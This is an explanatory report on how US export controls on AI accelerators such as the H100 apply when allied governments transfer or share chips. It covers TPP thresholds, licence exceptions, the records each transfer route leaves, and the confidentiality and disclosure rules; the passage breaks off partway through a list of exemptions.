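# Monitoring and verifying transfers of controlled AI chips between allied governments

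## Controlled AI chips and the ways governments can reallocate them

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100. The United States controls exports of the most powerful accelerators through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civil and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the regulations. The main aim of the chip controls is to keep these accelerators from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Many allied governments, meaning those tied to the United States or to each other by a defence treaty, can buy accelerators in quantity. A government that has them may then pass some to an ally or let the ally use them remotely. Monitoring either kind of transfer means finding out whether it has happened, on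 what scale and by what route.

An accelerator is fast because it does many multiplications and additions at the same time. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes data-centre accelerators from gaming chips by their parallel processing, memory bandwidth and specialised AI features. A single chip would take too long to train a large model, so operators put several accelerators, often eight, into a server and link the servers with fast networks. Thousands of chips can then work on one model together. The number of chips a government has therefore matters more than whether it has any particular chip, because that number limits how large a model it can train within a few months and how many people or machines a finished model can serve.

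The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) has justified the controls on military grounds. It linked advanced chips and supercomputers to weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and argued that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all three. BIS was concerned with China, but its argument does not depend on who owns the chips, so an ally that receives 10,000 accelerators gains a military resource as well as a scientific one.

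Cloud companies are among the largest holders of AI chips; CSIS names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the leading operators of very large data-centre networks. Governments hold chips through national laboratories, defence ministries and publicly funded supercomputing centres that give time to universities and firms. The owner of a chip is often not its user. A ministry may rent chips from a cloud company for years without owning any, and a university group may run its work on a supercomputer that the state owns. A count of a government's chips should therefore give separate figures for those it owns and those it uses.

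Suppose country A holds 40,000 H100-class accelerators, in 5,000 servers of eight chips each, and gives its ally B the use of 10,000 of them, or 1,250 servers. This is a reallocation, in which one government gives another the possession, ownership or use of accelerators. Cloud computing time is also reallocated if A's government has reserved it for itself and lets B have it, but if the cloud company sells the time to B on its own account, that is an ordinary sale, even though the same company runs the same chips in both cases.

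### How US law defines a controlled chip

The EAR arrange controlled goods in a list of numbered entries. Entry 3A090 covers the chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers that contain them, so an eight-chip server is a controlled item in its own right. (Some chips and servers fall under related paragraphs of other entries, which end in ".z".) The text of 3A090 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) rests on a measure called total processing performance, or TPP:

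TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. By convention, data sheets count each step as two operations, which is why the formula has a factor of 2, and 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the manufacturer's advertised rate. If the two numbers multiplied have different bit lengths, the larger bit length is used. Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs are added together, and if it handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

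The server version of the H100 has a peak rate of about 990 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives

TPP ≈ 990 × 16 ≈ 15,840

or roughly 16,000. At 8 bits the rate doubles and the result stays the same. It is easy to get twice the right answer from a brochure, because Nvidia also advertises a higher rate for "sparse" matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros, and BIS counts only the dense rate. A calculation by the news site TechCrunch, relayed in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), gives a check: it equates 12 million TPP with about 750 H100s, which is 16,000 each.

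In the 2025 text, paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which is less than a third of the H100's. It also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. Without this second test, a designer could stay under 4,800 by making smaller chips, and the buyer would install more of them. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of about 6.7, so 3A090.a covers it. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a weaker class of chips, and 3A090.c covers the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators depend on. When BIS issued new controls in November 2026, it again used 3A090 and 4A090 to define their scope, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight.

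The "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs. It is about 128,000 for one of A's servers, 640 million for A's whole stock and 160 million for the share going to B. These figures are upper limits, because TPP is a theoretical peak, and they don't account for a chip's memory capacity or the speed of the links between servers. TechCrunch's figure of 750 chips applies equally to the H100 and its successor, the H200, which has considerably more memory and is better for many purposes. If A swapped H100s for the same number of B's H200s, the aggregate TPP on each side would not change.

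### Export, re-export and in-country transfer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's definition of an export includes any actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, in any manner. The bureau's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a re-export as a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. Its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

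Exports and re-exports can also include events in which no goods move, such as showing controlled technology to a foreign national or transferring ownership or control of certain spacecraft. For an installed chip, the test is whether it moves to another country or its use or user changes. Whether the event then needs a licence depends on the destination, the parties and the purpose.

### Four routes from one government to another

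The simplest route is to ship the servers. A's technicians disconnect 1,250 of them, crate them and send them to a data centre in B. This is a re-export whether B has bought the servers or borrowed them for two years. It also leaves the most traces, including freight records, customs papers, a half-empty hall in A and extra servers in B.

In a change of holder in place, the servers stay where they are. A's government signs them over to B's defence ministry, the same engineers continue to maintain them, and B's staff decide what runs on them. This fits the definition of an in-country transfer because the end user has changed within A, even though the new user belongs to another state. A sale with an immediate lease back to A is harder to classify. The owner changes, but the definition depends on the user and the use, which stay the same.

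Suppose instead that A redirects part of its order. A has ordered 5,000 servers and received 3,750. Before the last 1,250 leave the factory, A asks the supplier to deliver them to B. If they leave from the United States, this is an export to B. If they leave from a factory in a third country, it is a re-export from there. A never possesses or ships these chips. Anyone who relies on A's published order will count 40,000 chips for A when it has 30,000, and will miss the 10,000 that went to B.

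The last route is shared access, also called pooling, in which B's researchers receive accounts on A's machines and send their work over a network. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to advise that providing computing capacity falls outside the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's legal alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to it. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), officials said the rule was meant to stop people from using remote computing in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

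The new control covers data centres that provide more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it also covers later changes of use, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. B's share in the example is more than thirteen times the threshold. But B is an ally and its ministries are not companies from an embargoed country, so the control does not apply unless B lets such a company use the chips.

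Shared access also makes the number of chips ambiguous. "The use of 10,000 chips" for a year is 87.6 million chip-hours (10,000 × 8,760 hours). B could take those hours as either 10,000 chips running all year or all 40,000 of A's chips for one week in four. The second arrangement lets B run much larger jobs during its turn, which may be worth more to a ministry that needs one big model soon. A chip's location shows almost nothing about who is using it. CSIS gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor. It adds that the large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so an operator with idle capacity could give some of it away without reducing anyone else's share.

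All four routes leave A with the use of 30,000 chips, or the equivalent in time, but they differ in what an outsider would count. The table assumes that B buys the servers in every case except shared access.

| Route | Chips A ordered | Chips standing in A | Chips A owns | Chips A can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment | 40,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Change of holder in place | 40,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
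| Redirected order | 40,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Shared access | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 on average |

If government A orders AI servers and later reallocates some to government B, A's original orders will not show the change. A perfect count of the hardware in A's buildings would reveal that servers had been shipped out, and that servers redirected before delivery had never arrived. It would not reveal that B had taken over servers without moving them, or that A was sharing access with B. Ownership records would reveal the takeover if B had bought the servers, but might not if B had only become their authorised user. Detecting shared access requires evidence of use, such as accounts, job records, network traffic, or information from someone who knows of the agreement.

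### Secret from whom

A claim that government A "secretly" gave government B 10,000 chips is incomplete unless it specifies who did not know about the transfer. At least three observers matter, and they learn different things.

BIS, the US licensing authority, receives the licence applications and reports that companies must file. If A needs a licence to re-export the servers, BIS will know the item, the quantity and the parties before the servers leave. If A doesn't need a licence or have to file a report, BIS may have no official record of the re-export.

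Another government may learn of the transfer in confidence from A or B, or through its own intelligence work. The claim has to be specific here too, since A might tell one ally but not another. A rival's intelligence service might notice B's new capability without knowing whose chips B is using.

The public can learn about transfers from announcements, budgets, procurement notices and the press, but it cannot see the files of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). When a commenter on the 2022 controls asked for fuller release of licensing data, BIS replied that a statute requires it to withhold certain categories of information unless release is in the national interest, with limited exceptions for requests from the responsible committees of Congress. A transfer between two allies could therefore be licensed and comply with every rule, yet be unknown outside a few offices, so a lack of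 published cases is poor evidence that allies do not make such transfers. BIS can also learn of an arrangement from the news, as when a science ministry publicly announces a shared computing scheme that required no filing with BIS.

Who needs to know about a reallocation depends on the reason for monitoring it. A legislature that funded 40,000 accelerators for its own scientists has an interest in knowing that a quarter of them are now used by a foreign ministry, and telling BIS does not inform that legislature. Among allies the concern is more often trust. A third ally, C, may have agreed to joint projects on the understanding that A's whole stock was available, or may object to learning of the arrangement from a newspaper. Monitoring can also damage trust. CSIS warns that intrusive controls push even close partners towards other suppliers, and cites governments, including Spain's and Portugal's,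 that reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter partly because of US control through its software.

Rivals have military reasons to want to know how much computing power a government can use. A rival that counts only the chips located in B will underestimate B's computing power by 160 million TPP if B uses chips located in A. Governments may have good reasons to want rivals to make this mistake and to keep the location of their military computing secret, so the case for disclosure to a legislature or an ally does not extend to public disclosure.

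The way governments reallocate chips would matter more if a future treaty limited computing power. If the treaty capped each country at 500 million aggregate TPP, country A, with 640 million, would be over the cap. If A ships 10,000 chips to country B, its total drops to 480 million and it complies. If A sells the chips to B but leaves them where they are, it complies with a cap on ownership but exceeds a cap on chips located in its territory. If A only shares access to the chips, it exceeds both caps and would comply only if the treaty counted use, which is the hardest of the three to measure.

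## Deciding whether a transfer between allies needs a licence

A government that transfers accelerators to an ally may need permission under both its own export law and that of the United States. The US rules changed on 19 November 2026, when the interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect. Under the current Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US part of the decision depends on five questions.

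1. Do the EAR apply to the item, and does it fall under entry 3A090, entry 4A090 or a related ".z" paragraph?
2. Do such items need a licence for the destination country?
3. Does the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, have its headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo?
4. Does the recipient plan a use that needs a licence anywhere in the world?
5. If a licence requirement applies, does an exclusion or a licence exception lift it?

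A licence exception is a standing permission, subject to stated conditions, for shipments that would otherwise need a licence. When H100s pass between most treaty allies, the answer to the first question is yes and the next three answers are no, so the sender needs no exception and doesn't have to apply to the US government for a licence. A government sender still has to work through the questions, because the EAR's definition of a "person" includes governments. A ministry that re-exports a chip formally has the same duties as a company.

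An interim final rule takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is taking comments on this rule until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster, so some details may change.

### Why US rules cover chips made abroad

US export rules apply to Nvidia's accelerators even though the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them and many never enter the United States. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*, these rules cover all items of US origin, everything exported from the United States, foreign-made products with more than a minimum share of US content (generally 25 per cent), and certain foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of US technology or production equipment.

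Direct products matter most for accelerators. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the foreign direct product rule lets BIS control a product that is made entirely outside the United States, contains no American parts and never passes through an American port. The product only has to come from a US design, US design software or equipment designed in the United States. An H100 qualifies on its design alone. A European company that designed its own accelerator would probably still have it made on American equipment, so its chips would likely qualify too.

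The rule also has a destination test. For advanced chips, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, published in January 2025, extended that test to items "destined to any location worldwide", so every destination meets it. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but, as Morrison Foerster notes, kept this worldwide scope.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence, as when an H100 is re-exported from Britain to Japan. Because the chip stays under US jurisdiction, BIS can later require a licence by adding a country to a list, and the requirement will apply to the next re-export even if the holder bought the chip years before.

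### The AI Diffusion Rule and its rescission

For much of 2025 and 2026, BIS enforced less than the printed regulations required. In January 2025, a few days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send the most powerful accelerators to any country. To ease trade with countries that raised no security concern, it also added licence exceptions and revised an existing authorisation for approved data centres. A shipment from Britain to Japan would have needed either a licence or one of these exceptions.

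In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, but it left the text in place. On 8 June 2026, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* still contained the worldwide requirement in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. BIS formally removed the requirement in November. According to Holland & Knight, the new rule replaced it with more targeted controls and abolished two licence exceptions, AIA and LPP, along with the authorisation for approved data centres.

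Investigators must judge a claim about a past transfer by the rules BIS was enforcing on that date. Suppose A sent H100s to Japan in April 2026 without a licence. An investigator who looks up § 742.6 as printed that month could conclude that A broke the law, even though BIS had said a year earlier that it would not enforce the section's licence requirement for destinations like Japan.

### Destinations that need a licence now

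BIS places countries that raise national security concerns in Group D:1, those that raise missile technology concerns in D:4, and those under a US arms embargo in D:5. Countries in Groups A:5 and A:6 get easier treatment under some licence exceptions. The November rule restored the licence requirement that had applied to D:1, D:4 and D:5 before the AI Diffusion Rule. That requirement exempted any country that was also in A:5 or A:6.

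Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) lists the countries affected as of October 2023. They include China, Russia and Iran, but also Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. Several of the last six host American forces, so military cooperation with Washington doesn't guarantee that a country can receive chips without a licence. At the time, BIS reviewed applications for countries outside D:5 with a presumption of approval. Group membership changes, so a decision in a real case depends on the current list in supplement no. 1 to part 740 of the EAR.

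The November rule also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS found an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would go on to China or other countries of concern. The requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within each country. Some of these countries are US allies by treaty. Thailand has a long-standing defence commitment from the United States, and Brazil is a party to the Rio Treaty, the mutual defence pact of the Americas.

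An exclusion lifts the requirement in these five countries when the recipient or end user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. To use it, the sender must report to BIS, which has published instructions for submitting what it calls an exclusion note. A Singaporean ministry cannot qualify, but it might rent computing time from an American cloud company that qualifies and has a data centre in Singapore. BIS would learn about the company's chips from the exclusion note, but not necessarily about the ministry's contract.

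The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a partner of the United States without a defence treaty, has its own arrangement. BIS announced on 10 July 2026 that it was easing export controls for the country. The November rule nevertheless requires a licence for accelerators going there. Holland & Knight describes an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. A copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 has a supplement for listing the recipients and end users in the UAE that may receive certain advanced computing items without a licence. Approval therefore applies to named organisations, so a company's approval does not extend to an Emirati ministry in the same city.

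Neither the 2023 list nor BIS's November 2026 additions include any NATO member, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand or the Philippines. H100-class servers going to a government user in one of these countries therefore do not require a BIS licence because of their destination alone. This could change quickly, because A&O Shearman note that the Commerce Secretary may designate further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Morrison Foerster describe a conditional 30-day grace period for shipments already on their way when the November rule took effect.

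### The user, its parent company and the end use

A transfer to a licence-free destination may still need a licence if the recipient belongs to a company from an embargoed country. Since November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced computing items to any entity that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the entity itself is located. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, some exporters were unsure whether this requirement had lapsed too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that it still applied, because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule and the non-enforcement policy covered only the newer requirements based on destination. The guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already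 had.

National Law Review's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026) concludes that exporters cannot rely on the recipient's physical location. A ministry has no parent company, but it may hire a contractor to run its data centre. If B's defence ministry wants A to deliver 1,250 servers to a hosting firm in B's capital, A has to find out who owns the firm. If the firm's parent company is Chinese, the delivery could need a licence even though B is a close ally. A must also check the parties against the US government's lists of restricted organisations. If any party is on the Unverified List, which names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS has been unable to confirm, A cannot use any licence exception.

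Some end uses need a licence in any country. They include certain weapons uses and, since November, large-scale remote computing for companies from Macau or D:5 countries. These requirements can still apply when a licence exception covers the destination. BIS's *Part 740*, which contains the licence exceptions, refers exporters to part 744 of the EAR for restrictions on end uses and end users.

The November rule also requires some paperwork for transfers that need no licence. A party that sends covered chips to a foreign data centre without BIS authorisation must tell the recipient that switching later to the restricted remote-computing use will require authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). It must also tell the recipient to follow BIS's guidance on checking customers, and BIS expects it to keep records of the data centre's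 customer checks. If the data centre won't supply enough information, the sender must resolve the problem before shipping. The files of A and B may therefore hold a dated letter that identifies the transaction, but neither side has to send BIS a copy routinely.

### Licence exception GOV

If a transfer between governments requires a licence, the exception most likely to be relevant is licence exception GOV. eCFR's *§ 740.11 Governments, international organizations, international inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives its text as of 8 June 2026. Paragraph (b) covers transactions in which the US government takes part, and paragraph (c) covers cooperating governments and NATO. The table lists the clauses that could apply to accelerators.

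| Clause | What it permits | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| (b)(2)(ii) | Transfers by or to a US agency | For the agency's official use, or for a lawful US programme with foreign governments |
| (b)(2)(iii)(A) | Transfers for a US agency's own use | A contract with the agency, and a US person as recipient |
| (b)(2)(iii)(B) | Transfers in support of a US cooperative programme with a foreign government | An agreement in force, a contract with a US agency, and written authorisation from the agency responsible |
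| (b)(2)(iii)(C) | Temporary transfers in support of a foreign assistance or sales programme | A contract, written authorisation, and return within four years unless BIS rules allow another outcome |
| (b)(2)(iii)(D) | Transfers at the Defense Department's direction under a cross-servicing agreement | An agreement in force, a contract, and written authorisation |
| (b)(2)(iv) | Transfers directed by the Defense or Energy Department | An official written request or directive |
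| (b)(2)(vii) | Transfers of microelectronics under a contract with a US agency | A contract that provides for the transfer |
| (c)(2)(i) | Transfers to an agency of a cooperating government | Official use within the territory of any cooperating government |
| (c)(2)(ii) | Transfers to a cooperating government's military, or to NATO | Official use, with no limit on territory in the clause itself |

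Each clause of paragraph (b) in the table requires a US agency to be a party to the transfer, to contract for it or to order it, so A and B cannot use the paragraph for an arrangement of their own. They also cannot qualify by routing the servers through a US agency, because (b)(2)(ii) does not apply when the agency merely passes on goods for someone outside the US government.

The written authorisation for a cooperative programme must state the items it covers, the end users and recipients, and any restrictions on the transfer. A cross-servicing agreement, under which armed forces supply each other with logistic support, requires an authorisation with the same contents. The agency responsible for the programme or agreement issues the document, so the Pentagon or the Energy Department may hold the best evidence of a transfer, and BIS may have no copy. For an export from the United States under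 any clause of (b)(2)(iii), the exporter must also file electronic export information in the Automated Export System and name GOV as the authority.

Some of these conditions still apply after delivery. Anyone who received servers under (b)(2)(iii) must obtain any required authorisation before reselling or re-exporting them outside the original terms. Destroyed items and transfers under US arms export and foreign assistance law are exempt. If A received its servers through a cooperative programme with the United States, the programme's documents may restrict what A can do with them even when B is a licence-free destination.

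Paragraph (c) comes closest to covering a transfer that two allies arrange themselves. It defines cooperating governments as the national governments of countries in Group A:1, plus those of Singapore and Taiwan. Group A:1 consists mostly of members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on controlling arms and dual-use goods. Paragraph (c) excludes several items, including certain encryption equipment in entry 5A002. Some AI servers fall under a ".z" paragraph of that entry, so the sender needs the exact classification of each server before relying on GOV.

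Section 740.2 limits all licence exceptions, including GOV. In the version of 7 December 2025, its paragraph (a)(9)(ii) applied to covered chips going to D:1, D:4 or D:5 countries that were not also in A:5 or A:6, and to entities in any country whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country. For these transfers BIS allowed only paragraph (b) of GOV and a few unrelated exceptions, such as the one for replacement parts. This affects allied forces abroad. If Britain wanted to send H100 servers to its own troops in Jordan, paragraph (c)(2)(ii) of GOV would cover the shipment, but § 740.2 would prevent Britain from using it while Jordan remained in one of the restricted groups.

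Singapore is the difficult case. The December 2025 restriction did not cover it, so that version of § 740.2(a)(9) did not stop a Singaporean ministry from receiving accelerators under paragraph (c). Since November 2026, such a transfer has needed a licence or an exception. Whether paragraph (c) is still available depends on whether BIS extended § 740.2(a)(9)(ii) to the five added countries at the same time. Singapore's inclusion in the definition of cooperating governments does not settle this, because § 740.2 overrides that definition.

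BIS named Singapore as a diversion risk, which would be a reason to close the exception. But the concern was diversion to China, and a ministry that uses its own servers is a less likely channel for that than a trading company. The December 2025 text of § 740.2 stopped at paragraph (a)(25), but the supplement on the UAE refers to a paragraph (a)(26), so BIS has amended the section since then. A sender should assume that it needs a licence until it has checked the current text or obtained an answer from BIS.

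### The ally's own export law

Allied governments have their own lists of controlled goods, and a US decision that no licence is required does not bind them. The lists share a base in the Wassenaar Arrangement but do not have to match the US entries. The Wassenaar entry for high-performance computers uses adjusted peak performance, which counts only operations on numbers of 64 bits or more. The US entry 3A090 uses total processing performance, which also counts the shorter formats that AI mostly uses. An eight-chip H100 server may well meet both tests, but the sender has to classify it separately under each law.

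Regulation (EU) 2021/821 governs dual-use goods in the European Union. Listed items need authorisation to leave the EU but move freely between member states, apart from the especially sensitive items in the regulation's Annex IV and a few national exceptions. A general authorisation, EU001, covers exports of most listed items to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Exporters that use it must notify or register with their national authority and keep records, but they don't need approval for each shipment.

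The UK kept a version of EU001 after it left the EU, which the Export Control Joint Unit administers along with the UK's other open general licences. Japan controls exports under its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry administers. The ministry issues individual licences, and bulk licences that let approved exporters make repeated shipments. When Japan is the recipient, this law matters mainly if Japan later sends the servers to a third country.

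An open licence leaves less evidence than an individual one. An exporter applying for an individual licence names the goods, the quantity and the recipient before shipment. Under an open licence, the licensing authority may know only that the exporter has registered, and the details stay in the exporter's files unless an inspector asks for them. Countries differ on whether the state needs a licence for its own shipments, so the authority may have no record of a ministry moving its own servers.

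### From the United Kingdom to Japan

Suppose the British government ships 1,250 servers from a state data centre to a Japanese ministry. The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply, and the servers are covered items. The UK needs no US licence or licence exception, because Japan is a licence-free destination, the ministry has no foreign parent, and it plans to train models for its own use. If the servers are on the British control list, the UK's version of the EU001 general export authorisation would normally cover them.

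BIS receives no application, and the Automated Export System has no entry because it records exports from the United States. The British sender has the contract, the classification of the servers, any registration for the open licence, and the letter about later changes of use. Britain's tax and customs authority has an export declaration, Japanese customs has an import declaration, and the carrier has the freight papers. Together these records could establish the number of servers, but they are spread over two countries and no single office has them all.

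Other routes between the two governments would leave different records. If the servers stay in Britain and the Japanese ministry becomes their user, the in-country transfer needs no US licence either. No customs office records it, so the only records are the agreement between the governments and the data centre's own files. If Britain instead redirects an order so that the servers go straight from a US factory to Japan, the exporter files in the Automated Export System, which gives the US government a record of the shipment. That record shows an ordinary export to Japan and does not have to include Britain's original order.

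### From Germany to France

A German research ministry sends servers to a French public supercomputing centre. The US analysis is the same as for Japan, because France is a licence-free destination, the user is a French public body, and no restricted end use is involved. EU law requires no export authorisation if the servers are not Annex IV items and France is their final destination.

The transfer from Germany to France creates few official records, and of the four shipments considered here it leaves the least for an outsider to find. Germany's licensing office receives no application, and EU goods moving between member states need no customs declaration. If the servers are listed dual-use items, the commercial documents must state that they are subject to control if exported from the EU. Germany and France would have these documents, the transport papers and their own inventories. Larger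 traders also report movements of goods within the EU to their national statistics offices, but whether a transfer between public bodies appears in those figures depends on who makes it and on what terms.

### From the United Kingdom to Singapore

The British government next proposes to send servers to a ministry in Singapore. The item and user raise no difficulty, but Singapore is one of the five added countries, so the re-export needs a BIS licence unless an exclusion or exception applies. The exclusion for US-headquartered recipients does not cover a Singaporean ministry. Paragraph (b) of GOV would apply only if a US agency took part, for example through a joint American, British and Singaporean programme with written authorisation. The wording of paragraph (c) covers the transfer, but it is unclear whether § 740.2 allows its use here. Unless that is resolved, the UK should apply for a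 licence.

The application puts the transfer on file at BIS before the servers move. If the current text allows the use of paragraph (c) and the UK relies on it, BIS receives no application. A sender that uses an exception certifies that it has met the conditions and must keep records of the transaction. BIS may also require notice before a particular exporter uses an exception, and it can suspend an exception or stop a shipment in transit. Neither EU001 nor the British version of it covers Singapore, so if the servers are on the UK list, the sender needs a different open licence or an individual one. An individual licence would also put the transfer on file in London.

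### From a US national laboratory to Australia

A national laboratory of the Energy Department can export servers to an Australian research agency without a licence, because Australia is a licence-free destination and the recipient is a government agency that will use the servers for its own research. The laboratory doesn't need licence exception GOV, but GOV could cover the shipment if BIS began requiring licences for Australia. Clause (b)(2)(ii) of the exception covers transfers by a US agency under a lawful programme with a foreign government. It also covers contractor staff who provide scientific or technical support inside a government facility, which helps because private contractors run most of the national laboratories. Clause (b)(2)(iv) would apply if the Energy Department ordered the transfer in writing.

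This transfer leaves a US federal record even without a licence. Exporters must generally file electronic export information with the Census Bureau and US Customs and Border Protection for goods worth more than $2,500, and a single H100 server costs far more than that. The filing lists the recipient, quantity and value. The laboratory's property records should show what became of the servers, and Australian customs has the import declaration. If the laboratory keeps the servers and gives the Australians accounts on them, there is no shipment to declare, and the evidence is in the laboratory's list of users and the agreement between the two institutions.

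## Finding out whether a transfer must be made public

Allied governments can often transfer AI chips lawfully without public notice. No US, British or EU law requires a government to announce a transfer of AI chips as such. Disclosure duties apply to things that may accompany a transfer, such as a treaty, a purchase, a gift of public property or an arms sale. Two allies can avoid most of these duties if they use a non-binding memorandum, agree on a fair price and need no export licence. Where a duty does apply, it often requires only a confidential report to an agency or a committee.

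### Confidential licences and export filings

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), makes licensing information confidential (50 U.S.C. 4820(h)). This covers licence applications, licences, decisions on them, requests for classification advice, and anything the Commerce Department receives through a reporting requirement or an international agreement. The department must refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for this material unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release is in the national interest.

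If Britain applied to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence to send servers to a ministry in Singapore, a journalist could not obtain the file. Journalists also could not obtain anything an ally tells BIS under an information-sharing agreement. The statute restricts only US officials, so Britain and Singapore could still announce the transfer.

The filings that exporters make in the Automated Export System are also hard to get. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* makes them confidential and lets officials use them only for official purposes. When a US national laboratory ships servers to Australia, it therefore leaves a federal record that outsiders cannot read.

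Congress has better access. The chairman or the senior minority member of a responsible committee can ask for any of this information, and the department has to provide it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, can see it too. Neither the committees nor the GAO may freely share what companies submitted in confidence. A committee can publish it only if the full committee decides that withholding it is contrary to the national interest.

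On 19 November 2026, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee publicly released licensing information on Nvidia's and AMD's chips for China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The committee called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the history of the Export Control Reform Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) adds that the approvals ran to 11 May and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and that none of the approved chips had shipped as of May.

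The release confirms that BIS's files can give quantities for each buyer. It came six months after the date of the figures, during a political scandal over Nvidia's dealings with China. A transfer between two close allies is less likely to attract such attention, and if it needed no licence, a committee would have no application to request. An approved licence also does not prove that a transfer took place, as the unshipped Chinese orders show.

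### The 2025 law on licence reports

The U.S. Congress' *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025) requires BIS to send some licensing information to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee every year, without waiting for a request. For each application, the report must give the applicant, the item, the end user and its location, an estimated value, the date and BIS's decision. It must also give the date, place and result of any end-use check, in which an official checks that an item is going to, or is still with, its declared user. The first report was due by 19 August 2026.

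The law covers only recipients that are in a country under a US arms embargo (Group D:5) and on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, which name organisations that BIS subjects to extra licence requirements. A ministry in Japan, France or Australia meets neither condition, so a transfer to it would not appear in the report. The public may see only the report's aggregate statistics. Law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* points out that the committees could already request everything in the report.

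### Agreements with the United States

The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 is the main US law against secret international agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), Congress passed it because Presidents were increasingly making binding commitments without the Senate's approval, and sometimes without Congress knowing. In 2022 Congress extended the Act to some non-binding instruments. The Act applies only when the United States is a party, so it doesn't cover an agreement between Britain and Japan, even if all the chips involved are Nvidia H100s.

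The current text is 1 U.S.C. 112b, *United States international agreements and non-binding instruments; transparency provisions*. At least once a month, the Secretary of State must send the leaders of both chambers and the two foreign affairs committees the text of every international agreement concluded in the previous month. This monthly report is unclassified but may have a classified annex. The Secretary must also publish each agreement on the State Department's website within 120 days after it enters into force.

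Suppose the US Energy Department signs a binding agreement on 10 January to let an Australian agency use 10,000 accelerators, and the agreement enters into force on 1 June. The Energy Department must send the text to the State Department by 25 January. Congress should receive it in the next monthly report, but the public may have to wait until 29 September. An Australian team that used the chips from June to August would have finished before the text became public.

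The Act exempts five categories of agreement from publication, and three of them could easily apply to accelerators.

- Agreements that contain classified information, or information that another US law protects from disclosure. An agreement that included details of an export licence might qualify on that ground alone.
- Agreements on military operations, logistics support, or acquisition and cross-servicing.
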